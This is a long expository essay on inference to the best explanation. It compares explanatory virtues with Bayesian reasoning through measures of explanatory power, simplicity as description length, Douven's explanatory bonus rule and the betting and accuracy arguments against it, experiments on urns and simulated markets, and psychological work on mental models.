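Einstein's particles of light explained how light knocks electrons out of metal, which the accepted wave theory could not easily explain. But they fitted so badly with that theory that in 1916 the physicist Robert Millikan called the proposal a "bold, not to say reckless, hypothesis". The tiny particles in Darwin's theory of heredity gave it a mechanism, but they also made it less simple and added an unsupported assumption, since nobody had ever seen one.

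We can't settle such conflicts by counting virtues. Suppose theory A is simpler than B, and B is simpler than C. From best to worst, the order is B, C, A for scope and C, A, B for fit with accepted theory. A beats B on two virtues out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so none of them is best overall. According to Dellsén, the philosopher Samir Okasha showed that this is a general problem. To combine the virtues, a scientist has to judge *how much* simpler one theory is than another and how much that matters compared with a difference in scope. There is no agreed scale for either judgement.

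### The loveliest and the likeliest explanation

Lipton distinguished the *loveliest* explanation, which would provide the most understanding if it were true, from the *likeliest*, which is the most probable given the evidence. Saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", or power to cause sleep, is likely but not lovely, because it only restates what it is meant to explain. A conspiracy theory that traces a dozen scattered events to one secret committee would explain a lot if it were true, but it is usually very improbable.

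If "best" means likeliest, then inference to the best explanation means believing the most probable explanation, which is sensible but doesn't help people find it. Lipton took "best" to mean loveliest, and held that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. He then had to explain why loveliness is a good guide, since the world we live in may not be the loveliest possible one. He called this problem Voltaire's objection, after the author of *Candide*, who mocked the idea that we live in the best of all possible worlds.

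One answer appeals to history. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell thought that no theory that unified very different kinds of facts had ever turned out to be false. His favourite example was Newton's physics, which Lipton also counted among the loveliest explanations in science. Physicists have since replaced it. A few failures wouldn't matter if lovely theories usually succeeded, but Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, points out that people remember the lovely theories that lasted and forget the ones scientists abandoned. Cabrera knows of no study that has counted both.

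Elliott (2021), in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, separates Lipton's idea of the best explanation, which relies on how much understanding an explanation would give, from Harman's, which relies on a list of virtues. As Dellsén reports, Elliott argues that the two can lead to different judgements, using the example of light from very distant stars. The standard explanation is that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old and light has always travelled at the same speed. Some creationists say that the universe is less than 10,000 years old and that light used to travel much faster. Either explanation, if true, would account for why we can see the stars, so Elliott holds that both would give us the same understanding. The standard explanation is clearly better on the virtues, because it fits the rest of physics and doesn't need a change in the speed of light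 adjusted to give the right result.

Lipton could reply that the creationist explanation provides less understanding because it creates a new mystery about why light slowed down. But he never said how to compare amounts of understanding, so it is hard to tell whether this reply works.

### Does more information mean less probability?

Van Fraassen argued on logical grounds that being a better explanation can't be a sign of truth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument, a better explanation has to be more informative, because that is part of what "explanation" means. But "a more informative theory cannot be more likely to be true", since it has more ways of being false.

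The claim about probability is correct when one theory extends another, because adding a claim to a theory can't make it more probable. Roche and Sober (2022), in *Purely Probabilistic Measures of Explanatory Power*, give the example of Jones, whose lung cancer was caused by both smoking and inhaling asbestos. "Smoking and asbestos" explains the cancer better than "smoking" does, but it is less probable unless the asbestos is certain. Cabrera notes that precision, scope and mechanism all tend to add content to a hypothesis too. Someone who wants to understand Jones's illness should therefore ask about the asbestos, even though it is safer to believe only that Jones smoked.

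Most rival explanations aren't more detailed versions of each other, though, and in those cases the more detailed one can easily be more probable. "A housemate came down at night and ate buttered toast" is more detailed than "a burglar ate something here", but on an ordinary morning it is far more probable. The details make it less probable than "a housemate had a snack", but that explanation was much more probable than the burglar one before the details were added.

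Van Fraassen could make his claim about probability true by defining the more informative theory as the less probable one. But then his other premise, that a better explanation must be more informative, becomes hard to believe. It would mean that the housemate could never be a better explanation than the burglar, because the housemate is more probable.

### Measuring explanatory power

Schupbach and Sprenger (2011), in *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, put a number on one part of explanatory goodness. They start from Peirce's idea that an explanation turns a surprising fact into a matter of course, and measure how far a hypothesis h makes the evidence e less surprising:

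power = [P(h | e) − P(h | not-e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not-e)].

Schupbach and Sprenger's formula scores how well a hypothesis h explains evidence e. The score is 1 if h guarantees e, 0 if h makes no difference to e, and −1 if h rules e out. They prove that no other formula meets seven conditions they consider reasonable. One condition is that h's score for explaining the falsity of e is the negative of its score for explaining e. Another is that adding an unrelated claim to h doesn't change its score.

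Suppose a patient has a rash. The cause could be a rare disease, a common infection or something else, and only one of these can be true. Their prior probabilities are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55, and the probabilities of a rash on each are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. These figures are illustrative. The overall probability of a rash is

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.26.

The probability of the rare disease given the rash is 0.045 / 0.26, or about 0.173. Without the rash it is 0.005 / 0.74, or about 0.007. The power of the rare disease is therefore (0.173 − 0.007) / (0.173 + 0.007), which is about 0.92. The same steps give the other rows.

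| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Common infection | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Something else | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.21 | −0.52 |

The rare disease explains the rash much more powerfully than the infection does, but the infection is more than three times as probable. The infection was eight times as probable to begin with, and the rash is only 2.25 times as probable given the rare disease as it is given the infection.

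As Roche and Sober point out, when several hypotheses explain the same evidence, this measure ranks them by likelihood alone. The staged snack therefore gets a perfect score of 1 for explaining the crumbs and butter, and beats a real snack. That isn't a mistake in the formula, which leaves out plausibility on purpose. But it means that nobody should infer the most powerful explanation without also looking at the priors. Power isn't the same as loveliness either. If opium's "dormitive virtue" counts as an explanation at all, it too scores 1, because it guarantees sleep. (People also separate the two judgements to some extent. Colombo, Bucher and colleagues (2015), in *Explanatory Value and Probabilistic Reasoning*, found that students' ratings of how well a hypothesis explained a single event could come apart from their ratings of how probable it was.)

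The statistician I. J. Good proposed a simpler measure in 1960, the logarithm of P(e | h) / P(e). It ranks the three diagnoses in the same order. The two measures differ when an irrelevant fact is added to the evidence. Einstein's theory of atoms explains Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. On Good's measure, it explains the jittering together with the mating season of the American green tree frog just as well as it explains the jittering alone. Schupbach and Sprenger find this absurd, and on their measure the power falls. In the medical example, adding that a coin the doctor tossed landed heads halves both P(e | h) and P(e). Good's ratio stays the same, but the rare disease's power on Schupbach and Sprenger's measure drops from 0.92 to 0.69.

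The frog example doesn't settle how irrelevant facts should affect a hypothesis that explains the evidence badly. If a coin is fair, ten tails in a row are very surprising. Vincenzo Crupi and Katya Tentori argue that adding irrelevant facts shouldn't make "the coin is fair" look like a less bad explanation, and on their measure it stays equally bad. Schupbach and Sprenger (2014), in *Explanatory Power and Explanatory Justice*, reply that the fairness of the coin has almost nothing to do with a body of evidence containing ten tails and a thousand facts about dice, so its explanatory power over all that evidence should be close to 0. They seem to be right about the combined evidence, but a person who wants to know about the ten tails wouldn't ask about the combined evidence.

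Roche and Sober have a more basic objection to all these measures. Suppose you throw a baseball, it hits a window at 65 miles an hour, and the window breaks. Mentioning the throw as well as the impact gives a fuller explanation. But given the impact, the throw doesn't make the breakage any more probable, so the fuller explanation scores no higher on these measures. Schupbach and Sprenger can answer that they only meant to measure the reduction of surprise, but then something else has to explain why it is valuable to know about the throw. *Causal Explanatory Power* proposes a change to Schupbach and Sprenger's measure for causal explanations, on the ground that it doesn't properly reflect how a cause's power varies with background knowledge.

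### Putting a number on simplicity

The measures of power leave out simplicity, but there are formal accounts of simplicity too. One, *minimum description length*, goes back to work by the computer scientist Jorma Rissanen in 1978. It considers how someone would send the evidence to another person as a string of bits, or zeros and ones. The message would start with a hypothesis, followed by a description of the evidence that uses the hypothesis to be as brief as possible. The best hypothesis makes the whole message shortest.

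Salmon's coin landed heads 63 times in 100 tosses. If the coin is fair, each toss takes one bit to report, so the message takes 100 bits. If it lands heads 60 per cent of the time, a code that uses fewer bits for heads can report the tosses in about 95.3. But the sender also has to state the bias, and choosing one of the eleven values 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent takes about 3.5 bits. The total is about 98.8 bits, so the biased-coin hypothesis gives a shorter message by about 1.2 bits. A hypothesis that listed every toss in advance would fit perfectly, but stating it would take about 100 bits, so it would save nothing over the fair coin.

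Choosing the hypothesis that gives the shortest message is closely related to the odds formula. The message states the hypothesis, then uses it to describe the evidence. The best code for an event with probability p uses −log₂ p bits, so each bit saved in describing the evidence corresponds to a doubling of the likelihood. If we also halve a hypothesis's prior for every bit needed to state it, the hypothesis with the shortest message has the highest posterior.

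The other account can favour simple hypotheses without giving them a higher prior. A flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over many possible results, so it can't give much to any one of them. Roche and Sober describe a trial in which cutting out fried food reduces heart disease by 10 per cent. One model predicted a reduction of between 9 and 11 per cent, another a reduction of between 2 and 20. If each spreads its probability evenly over its range, the narrow model makes a result close to 10 per cent nine times as probable. Its prediction was also riskier, since a reduction of 15 per cent would have refuted only that model.

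The coin shows how this penalty works when a hypothesis has an adjustable number. Suppose one hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and a more flexible one is that it has some bias, with every bias from 0 to 100 per cent equally probable. In 100 tosses, the flexible hypothesis makes every number of heads from 0 to 100 equally probable, at 1/101 or about 0.0099. A fair coin gives 50 heads with a probability of about 0.080, so that result favours the fair coin by 8 to 1, even though the flexible hypothesis could fit it just as well with the bias set to 50 per cent. A fair coin gives 63 heads with a probability of only 0.0027, so that result favours the flexible hypothesis by nearly 4 to 1. It would favour a bias of exactly 63 per cent over the fair coin by about 30 to 1, but nobody had proposed that bias before the tosses.

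The philosopher Leah Henderson uses similar reasoning to connect explanation with probability. As Dellsén describes her account, better explanations need less fine-tuning of their adjustable parts, which makes them more probable if we choose priors in a natural way. Asaph Hall's change to the law of gravity would do badly by this standard because it needed a very precisely adjusted exponent. Dellsén worries about the word "natural", since a critic can ask why those priors are the right ones.

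### Simple in which language?

Description length depends on the language of the message, so a change of notation can change which explanation gives the shortest message for the same tosses. If the sender states the coin's bias as a whole percentage instead of a multiple of ten, choosing among 101 values takes about 6.7 bits. Even with the best-fitting value, the message then takes 101.7 bits, which is longer than the message that assumes a fair coin.

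The American philosopher Nelson Goodman found a more troubling example. Something is "grue" if it is green and first examined before the year 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. In English, "all emeralds are green" looks much simpler than "all emeralds are grue". But in a language where "grue" and "bleen" were the basic words, the grue hypothesis would be the shorter one, because a speaker would have to define "green" as "grue if first examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen".

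The Bayesian penalty has a similar weakness, because it depends on what we choose to spread the probability evenly over. Spreading it evenly over possible biases gives different results from spreading it evenly over possible odds of heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there are usually several plausible ways to divide up the possibilities. Jonathan Weisberg has suggested using explanatory considerations to choose among them, but if we do, the calculation is no longer an independent argument for the virtues.

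The language objection has a partial answer. Translating between two general-purpose languages takes a fixed number of bits, however much evidence there is, so enough evidence can outweigh the difference. After 500 tosses with the same proportion of heads, the fair coin's message takes 500 bits, while the biased coin's takes about 480 with either notation. But this doesn't help with the emeralds, because every emerald examined before 2100 fits "green" and "grue" equally well.

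### Rivals with identical predictions

Some theories make the same predictions about every possible observation. The likelihood ratio between them is always 1, so no evidence can change their relative odds. Measures of explanatory power based on likelihoods also give them equal scores. Only their priors, or virtues that don't depend on the evidence, can separate them.

Einstein's special theory of relativity and Lorentz's ether theory are the standard example from physics. Both predict that moving rods shrink and moving clocks run slow. Lorentz attributed these effects to motion through the ether, and thought they were exactly the size needed to make that motion undetectable. Einstein needed no ether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most arguments for preferring Einstein's theory are based on its parsimony. Another argument is that Lorentz had to suppose that all the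 forces in nature make motion through the ether undetectable in the same way, whereas in Einstein's theory the effects follow from the structure of space and time.

Sober distinguishes two uses of parsimony that are easy to confuse here. Under the "razor of silence", physicists keep the shared predictions and say nothing about the ether. This position is at least as probable as Lorentz's theory because it claims less. Under the "razor of denial", they say that there is no ether. This further claim could be false, so it needs a reason to think an undetectable ether improbable. Van Fraassen regards simplicity as a reason for using a theory whether or not it is true, so he could recommend working with Einstein's theory while remaining agnostic about the ether.

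The same problem arises for experience as a whole. Perhaps the world is roughly as it seems, or perhaps you are a brain in a vat, and a computer is feeding you the experiences you would have in such a world. By design, both hypotheses predict the same experiences. Following Bertrand Russell, many philosophers answer that the ordinary world is the simpler explanation. That isn't obvious if simplicity means having few things, since a brain, a vat and a computer are far fewer than all the people, planets and stars. Defenders can reply that the computer would need a state for every object you seem to see, and a program for turning those states into experiences. This reply is fairly persuasive, but it measures simplicity by how much an explanation has to specify, not by how many objects it contains. Fit with accepted beliefs settles most everyday comparisons, but it doesn't help here, because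 nearly all of those beliefs came from the experiences that the computer would be producing.

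## Whether explanatory merit should count beyond probability

Once a reasoner has settled the priors and likelihoods, Bayes' rule fixes the posterior probability of every hypothesis. How well a hypothesis explains the evidence can then matter only through those priors and likelihoods. But some explanationists think a hypothesis deserves extra probability for being the best explanation, on top of what Bayes' rule gives it.

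Differences in probability judgements can explain many everyday disagreements about explanations, without giving explanatory merit any extra weight. Pettigrew (2021), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, describes how he and his friend Robert once passed an empty bathroom on their way to the kitchen. From the kitchen they saw a shadow go to the bathroom and come back, and then another shadow come out. Pettigrew thought they had missed Robert's mother going in, while Robert thought it was a ghost. Perhaps Robert found ghosts more credible to begin with, which is a difference in priors. Or perhaps both of them found ghosts improbable, but Robert thought a ghost would be quite likely to show itself in this way, which is a difference in likelihoods. The philosophical dispute is about whether two people who agreed on all these probabilities could still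 have a reason to disagree about the ghost.

### A bonus for the best explanation

Van Fraassen sketched a rule for awarding the extra probability in 1989, in order to attack it. Igor Douven has since made the rule precise and defended it. Like Bayes' rule, it starts by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood. It then adds a fixed bonus, c, to the result for the best explanation, and divides everything by the new total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

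new P(Hᵢ) = [P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) + bonus for Hᵢ] / [the sum of the same expression over all the hypotheses].

Hypotheses that tie for best share the bonus equally, and the others get nothing. If c is 0, the rule is just Bayes' rule.

Suppose we think it equally probable that a coin lands heads 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. We toss it once and it lands heads. The 75 per cent hypothesis explains this best, in the sense of making it most probable. With a bonus of 0.1, the two rules give these results.

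| Hypothesis | Prior × likelihood | Posterior by Bayes' rule | After adding the bonus | Posterior by the bonus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours heads (75%) | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.350 | 0.583 |
| Fair (50%) | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.278 |
| Favours tails (25%) | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.139 |

The effect builds up over several tosses. If the coin keeps landing heads, the probability that it favours heads rises above 0.9 after four tosses under the bonus rule and after six under Bayes' rule. But a fair coin has a 1 in 16 chance of starting with four heads and only a 1 in 64 chance of starting with six, so a run of heads will mislead users of the bonus rule more often.

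The order of the tosses also matters under the bonus rule. After heads and then tails, the rule gives a probability of 0.30 that the coin favours heads and 0.21 that it favours tails. After tails and then heads, the two figures swap. Bayes' rule gives 0.30 for each in either order, which seems right, since one head and one tail are no evidence for either side.

In this example, being the best explanation just means having the highest likelihood, which Bayes' rule already takes into account. The bonus therefore makes the reasoner respond more strongly to the evidence, but it doesn't reward simplicity, a known mechanism or any other virtue that likelihoods leave out. This limits what we can learn about explanation in general from experiments with coins and urns.

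### Bets that lose whatever happens

Van Fraassen's objection was a dilemma. If a rule for updating probabilities always agrees with Bayes' rule, talk of explanation is redundant. If it sometimes disagrees, someone who follows it can be led to accept a series of bets that each seem fair at the time but together lose money whatever happens. Van Fraassen thought following such a rule was irrational. He took the argument about bets from the philosopher David Lewis, who had presented it at a Princeton seminar in the 1970s.

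The coin shows how it works. Suppose a bookmaker knows that a gambler uses the bonus rule.

1. Before the toss, the bookmaker pays the gambler £60 for a ticket that obliges the gambler to pay £120 if the coin favours heads. They agree to cancel the sale if the toss lands tails. The gambler thinks £60 is fair because, by the probabilities before the toss, a coin that lands heads has a 0.5 probability of being one that favours heads.
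2. The gambler also bets £5 on heads at even odds. This seems fair too, because heads and tails are equally probable.
3. If the coin lands tails, they cancel the ticket and the gambler loses £5.
4. If it lands heads, the gambler wins £5. But the bonus rule has now raised the probability that the coin favours heads to 0.583, so £70 seems a fair price for buying the ticket back. The gambler sold it for £60, so the total loss is again £5.

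A gambler who used Bayes' rule would still value the ticket at £60 after seeing heads, and would lose nothing on it.

In the early 1990s Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms pointed out that a loss in one respect may be worth accepting for a benefit in another. Few people meet a bookmaker who knows their rule for changing their minds and offers exactly the bets that exploit it. If the bonus rule helped them in the situations they do meet, they might sensibly accept the risk of meeting such a bookmaker.

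Douven argued in 1999 that the bonus rule may not be at fault. The gambler loses by combining it with a rule about which bets to accept, so Douven thought we should judge whole packages of rules. He described a package that includes a bonus for explanation and avoids the sure loss, using a principle of Maher's about choosing bets. Roughly, under this principle, someone who sees the loss coming refuses the bet that would complete it.

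Pettigrew doubts that looking ahead is enough, because the last bet can still be the best choice by the gambler's own probabilities. If the bookmaker offers the ticket back for £69, a gambler who now values it at £70 should buy it, even if the earlier deals were foolish. The gambler could instead refuse the first deal, but that means turning down a price that seems fair today because they distrust the opinions they will hold tomorrow. That distrust is odd if they think the rule for forming those opinions is rational.

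Douven also showed that anyone can reach the same posteriors as the bonus rule by choosing different priors and then using Bayes' rule. This avoids the sure loss, but Pettigrew objects that it distorts the likelihoods. In the coin example, someone who thinks heads and tails equally probable would have to assign a probability of 0.81 to heads for a coin with a 75 per cent chance of landing heads. That conflicts with the *principal principle*, Lewis's rule that if we know the chance of an event, our probability for it should equal that chance.

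The bets are only part of the argument for Bayes' rule. Pettigrew also uses a result that Peter Brown published in 1976, building on work by I. J. Good. Suppose you must choose an updating rule now, before you receive some evidence and then make a decision. Judged by your present probabilities, the expected benefit of Bayes' rule is at least as high as that of any other rule, and strictly higher if you think the other rule might lead you to a worse choice. Pettigrew extends this result to a lifetime of decisions, assuming that the evidence you have at each time tells you which decision you face. This is harder to dismiss than the bookmaker argument, because it covers the ordinary decisions that were supposed to make up for the occasional loss.

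Douven answers that we care about how well a rule actually does, not how well we expect it to do. Pettigrew compares this to choosing a painkiller, where we take the one we expect to reduce the pain most precisely because we care about the actual pain and don't know in advance which will work best.

### Reaching the truth sooner

The benefit Douven claims for the bonus rule is speed. His simulations, as Pettigrew describes them, use an urn of ten balls, each violet or green, so there are eleven hypotheses about the number of violet balls. For each possible urn, a computer ran 1,000 sequences of 500 draws with replacement. It started with all eleven hypotheses equally probable and updated their probabilities under each rule after every draw.

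Douven then asked at which draw each rule was most likely to first raise the true hypothesis's probability above 0.9. That draw came earlier for the bonus rule whatever the urn contained, even when he required the probability to stay above 0.9 for the rest of the sequence. Douven and Schupbach (2015), in *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism*, argue that such speed has practical value. If people need a high probability before they may assert something or act on it, scientists who use the bonus rule can publish sooner, and stock traders who use it can buy sooner.

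Pettigrew replies with a deliberately terrible rule. It ignores the first nine draws, then after the tenth permanently assigns probability 1 to the urn containing as many violet balls as have turned up so far. If this rule is ever right, it is right on the tenth draw, so it beats both serious rules on Douven's measure. A version that always picks a number one away from that count would beat them too, because it can also be right only on the tenth draw, if that number happens to be correct. The measure therefore rewards rules for being quick when they are right, without counting how often they are wrong.

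The *Brier score* does count errors. It adds up the squared differences between the probability someone gives each hypothesis and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), so a lower score is better. Here are the scores for the coin after it has landed heads once.

| What is true | Bayes' rule | Bonus rule |
|---|---|---|
| The coin favours heads | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| The coin is fair | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| The coin favours tails | 1.06 | 1.16 |
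| Average, weighted by the Bayesian posteriors | 0.611 | 0.622 |

The bonus rule does much better when the best explanation is true and worse when it is false, and on average it does slightly worse. The average result holds beyond this example because Bayes' rule always has the best expected Brier score according to the reasoner's own priors and likelihoods.

Douven and Schupbach accept that Bayes' rule minimises expected inaccuracy but deny that this is the only reasonable goal. One might instead want to minimise the actual inaccuracy of each update, or to balance speed and precision well over a long inquiry. They conclude that the best rule depends on the context and the reasoner's goal.

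That is fair, but the bonus rule can beat Bayes' rule on average accuracy only if the best explanation is true more often than the priors and likelihoods imply. Pettigrew answers that someone who knows this should build it into their priors and then use Bayes' rule. Douven could reply that a habit may work well for people who don't know why it works. I think this is the best case for the bonus, but it makes the rule's value depend on facts about the world that somebody would have to check.

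### A test on a simulated stock market

De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes (2025), in *Assessing inference to the best explanation posteriors*, moved the comparison from urns to a standard computer model of a stock market, in which simulated traders follow four strategies. Two parameters of one strategy were unknown, and each could take 17 values, giving 289 hypotheses. The evidence was a summary of how prices behaved over 200 time steps.

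They changed Douven's rule because it leaves the size of the bonus open and gives no bonus to a hypothesis that explains the evidence almost as well as the best one. Their rules instead reward every hypothesis according to how well it explains the evidence, as scored by one of several measures. They compared these rules with Bayes' rule in 20 scenarios, which combined two versions of the market, five choices of the true hypothesis and two ways of scoring the results. One rule based purely on explanation did best in 15 scenarios, and Bayes' rule in three.

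The winning rule multiplies each hypothesis's likelihood by its Bayesian posterior, then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. This is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule twice to the same evidence. Counting evidence twice is usually a mistake, but it did little harm here because in each scenario the researchers used the outcome that was most probable under the true hypothesis. They therefore never tested the rules on an unlucky or misleading sample.

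Many of the wins were also small. In one scenario, the winning rule's distance from the truth was 0.964, against 0.974 for Bayes' rule. Each time, all the rules picked the same hypothesis as most probable, and that hypothesis was true for only one of the five choices. De Pretis and colleagues warn against sweeping claims that either approach is superior.

### The urn experiment

Whether people should give extra weight to explanation is a separate question from whether they do. Douven and Schupbach studied whether they do, using data from an experiment in which Schupbach interviewed 26 people individually. He showed each person two urns. Urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. He tossed a coin to choose an urn, without revealing which, and drew ten balls from it without putting any back.

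After each draw, the participants rated how well urn A and urn B each explained the draws so far, on a scale from extremely poor to extremely good. They also estimated the probability that the balls came from urn A. Since they knew the contents of both urns, Bayes' rule gives the exact probability after every draw.

Douven and Schupbach then tried to predict the probabilities people gave. The correct Bayesian probabilities alone accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in their answers. Adding the two explanatory ratings raised this to 90 per cent. A model with more inputs will always fit at least as well, so they also compared the models using the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra inputs. A difference of more than 10 counts as strong evidence against the worse model, and the model without the explanatory ratings was worse by over 120.

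They also replaced people's ratings with calculated scores for explanatory power. The improvement was much smaller. The best of the five measures they tried reached 86 per cent, and Schupbach and Sprenger's measure reached 84.

The ratings clearly carry information about people's answers that the correct probabilities don't, but it is less clear that judgements of explanation caused the answers. The same people gave the ratings and the probabilities at the same moments, so someone who overestimated the chance of urn A may have rated it a better explanation for that reason. Douven reported in 2016 that participants who gave more weight to explanation tended to be more accurate, which suggests that doing so did not reduce their accuracy in this task.

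### Does explaining the evidence add to it?

William Roche and Elliott Sober raised a more general objection in 2013, which doesn't depend on any particular bonus. Let O be an observation, H a hypothesis, and X the statement that H would explain O if both were true. They argued that once we know O, learning X makes no difference to the probability of H:

P(H | O, X) = P(H | O).

*Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* discusses their main example, which is about smoking. Suppose we know how often heavy smokers, casual smokers and non-smokers get lung cancer, but not whether smoking causes it. Based on these figures, Smith, a heavy smoker, has a 0.6 probability of having lung cancer. If we then learn that smoking causes lung cancer, the probability is still 0.6, because we already knew how often heavy smokers get it. The same is true when we infer smoking from cancer. If 70 per cent of people with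 lung cancer smoked heavily, then a patient with lung cancer has a 0.7 probability of having smoked heavily, whether smoking causes the cancer or is only correlated with it.

Kevin McCain and Ted Poston replied in 2014 that evidence can matter without changing a probability, by making that probability more *resilient*, or less likely to shift when new evidence comes in. Suppose two doctors both give the patient a 0.7 probability of having smoked heavily, but only one knows how smoke damages lung cells. If a small new study finds no link between smoking and cancer, the doctor who knows only the statistics has more reason to reconsider. McCain and Poston concluded that explanatory knowledge is relevant evidence even where Roche and Sober's equation holds.

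They are right that resilience matters, especially to someone deciding whether to collect more data. But their reply doesn't refute the equation, so it doesn't support a bonus, which would raise the probability itself.

A better reason to doubt that the equation holds widely is that the example's statistics are so good. If the records covered only a dozen patients, learning that smoking causes cancer would give us reason to think the pattern in them probably wasn't luck, and so should raise the probability that the patient had smoked. In most everyday cases, such as the one about Tim and Harry, there are no records, so people have to estimate the probabilities from their understanding of how the world works.

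### Explanation as a guide to the probabilities

Several philosophers have used this idea to reconcile explanation with Bayes' rule. Lipton proposed that people use explanatory considerations to work out their priors and likelihoods, which would make an explanation's loveliness a guide to its probability. Samir Okasha gave the example of a doctor who examines an injured child and thinks that a torn ligament explains the symptoms better than a pulled muscle. The doctor reasons that children of that age often tear ligaments but very rarely pull muscles, and that the symptoms are just what one would expect from a torn ligament. In the odds formula, the first reason is a higher prior and the second a higher likelihood, so the doctor has reached the Bayesian ranking without calculating anything.

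On this view, inference to the best explanation is a shortcut for people who find probabilities hard to handle. As Dellsén notes, it suits comparisons better than absolute judgements. The doctor has good reason to test the ligament before the muscle, but hasn't considered every other injury and so can't say how probable a torn ligament is.

Using explanation as a shortcut works only if good explanations tend to have high priors or likelihoods, and Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that they do. This problem is more serious than critics' complaint that explanation is philosophically uninteresting if it is only a shortcut, since an ideal reasoner could do without it. An ideal reasoner may not need the shortcut, but the claim is about how doctors should think.

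The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an imaginary neighbour to illustrate the problem. The neighbour thinks explanation has nothing to do with probability but, for no reason, gives the best explanations even higher priors than an explanationist would. Since probability theory allows any consistent priors, it is unclear what the neighbour would have to change to follow Lipton's advice.

Jonathan Weisberg answers that explanation should constrain the priors, so that some consistent sets of priors are still wrong. Weisberg would spread probability evenly over the possibilities and use explanatory considerations to choose how to divide them up. Suppose one of three housemates or a burglar left the crumbs. The burglar gets a probability of 1/2 if we divide the possibilities into "a housemate" and "a burglar", but 1/4 if we list the four people separately. Where several divisions remain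 reasonable, Weisberg would average the results, using explanatory considerations to set the weights. With equal weights, the burglar would get 3/8.

Weisberg admits that the proposal is incomplete. Nobody has said how explanatory considerations would fix the weights, and there may be too many reasonable divisions to average over. Dellsén also asks why rationality should require priors that favour good explanations. Some defenders answer that without such constraints we couldn't justify any predictions about the future, but this shows only that it would be nice if the constraints were correct.

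Marc Lange traces the preference to background knowledge. If a new fact probably has the same kind of explanation as similar facts that we already understand, a hypothesis that offers that kind of explanation becomes more probable. The same reasoning makes a single faulty part a good guess when a remote control breaks, and it needs no general rule in favour of good explanations.

### Explanation and outright belief

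Another way to reconcile the two is to apply them to different kinds of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that inference to the best explanation may govern beliefs that we simply hold or don't, while Bayes' rule governs degrees of belief. This fits Harman's original rule, but the connection between the two kinds of belief remains unsettled.

*Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* develops the idea by rejecting the *Lockean thesis*, according to which we are justified in believing something exactly when its rational probability is high enough. The philosopher Lara Buchak has a well-known example against the thesis. Either Jake or Barbara stole your phone, and all you know is that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The probability that Jake did it is about 0.91, but Buchak thinks you shouldn't *believe* that he did.

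In the paper's variant of the example, men and women are equally likely to steal phones, but you learn that somebody had emailed you pictures proving that Jake was involved in a crime. Suppose this also makes the probability that he took the phone 0.91. Believing that he did it now seems justified. According to the paper, this is because his guilt would help you understand the theft, since he would have wanted to destroy the pictures. Explanatory merit can therefore help to justify a belief without making it more probable.

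Another of Buchak's cases makes this less convincing. If a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time says that Jake took the phone, it seems reasonable to believe it, even though the witness has said nothing about Jake's motive. A defender could reply that Jake's guilt would explain why the witness named him, whereas it wouldn't explain a statistic about men. But in the case of the emailed pictures, Jake's guilt doesn't explain the pictures. The pictures help to explain the theft, so the defender has to say why such different explanatory links should justify belief in the same way.

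Nevin Climenhaga argued in 2017 that full belief in the best explanation can also lead to contradictions, because the best explanation of some evidence at one level of detail can be inconsistent with the best explanation at another. Degrees of belief avoid this problem, and many decisions depend on them rather than on full belief. If you had time to search only one bag for the phone, you should search Jake's in all three cases, even the one in which Buchak thinks you shouldn't believe he took it.

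## How people use knowledge of the world to judge plausibility

Philosophers who argue about Bayes' rule mostly take a reasoner's priors and likelihoods as given, but psychologists have studied how people arrive at such judgements. According to their theories, people judge an account by using what they know about the world to imagine the events it describes, and seldom by working out a probability. They find the account plausible if the events fit together.

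### Thinking with models

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that people think by running small-scale models of the world in their heads. Philip Johnson-Laird later developed this idea into a theory of reasoning. *Causal reasoning with mental models* (Khemlani, Barbey and Johnson-Laird, 2014) applies the theory to cause and effect. A *mental model* represents one way things could be. Its structure matches that of the situation, so a model of a series of events can unfold in time. People build models of what they hear or read and check what is true in them. A conclusion seems necessary if it holds in every model, probable if it holds in most, and possible if it holds in at least one.

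People build a mental model of a single situation from their world model, which is their whole stock of beliefs. For example, the claim that some deficiency causes rickets allows, on its own, three possibilities: a deficiency with rickets, rickets from some other cause, and neither. People who know that only a lack of vitamin D causes rickets never build a model of the second possibility. They can infer that a patient with no deficiency doesn't have rickets, although nobody told them there are no other causes.

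People draw on the same knowledge when they invent explanations. In one problem, participants were told that if someone pulled the trigger, the gun fired. They were then told that someone had pulled the trigger but the gun hadn't fired, and were asked why. Most said something like "someone unloaded the gun and so there were no bullets in it", although the problem didn't mention bullets. In another version, participants were given the same rule but told only that the gun hadn't fired. This implies that nobody pulled the trigger, but many people still preferred a causal explanation, even though it adds an event and people often prefer explanations with fewer causes.

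In an unpublished study that Khemlani and colleagues describe, people read that David put a book on the shelf, the shelf collapsed and the vase broke. When the researchers contradicted the first sentence, only 30 per cent still believed that the vase broke. Other participants read that Robert heard a creak in the hall closet, the faucet dripped and the lawn sprinklers started. When they learned that Robert hadn't heard a creak, all of them still believed that the sprinklers started. Nobody told the first group that the book brought down the shelf, or that the vase was near it. They inferred these links themselves, so doubting the first event led them to doubt the later ones.

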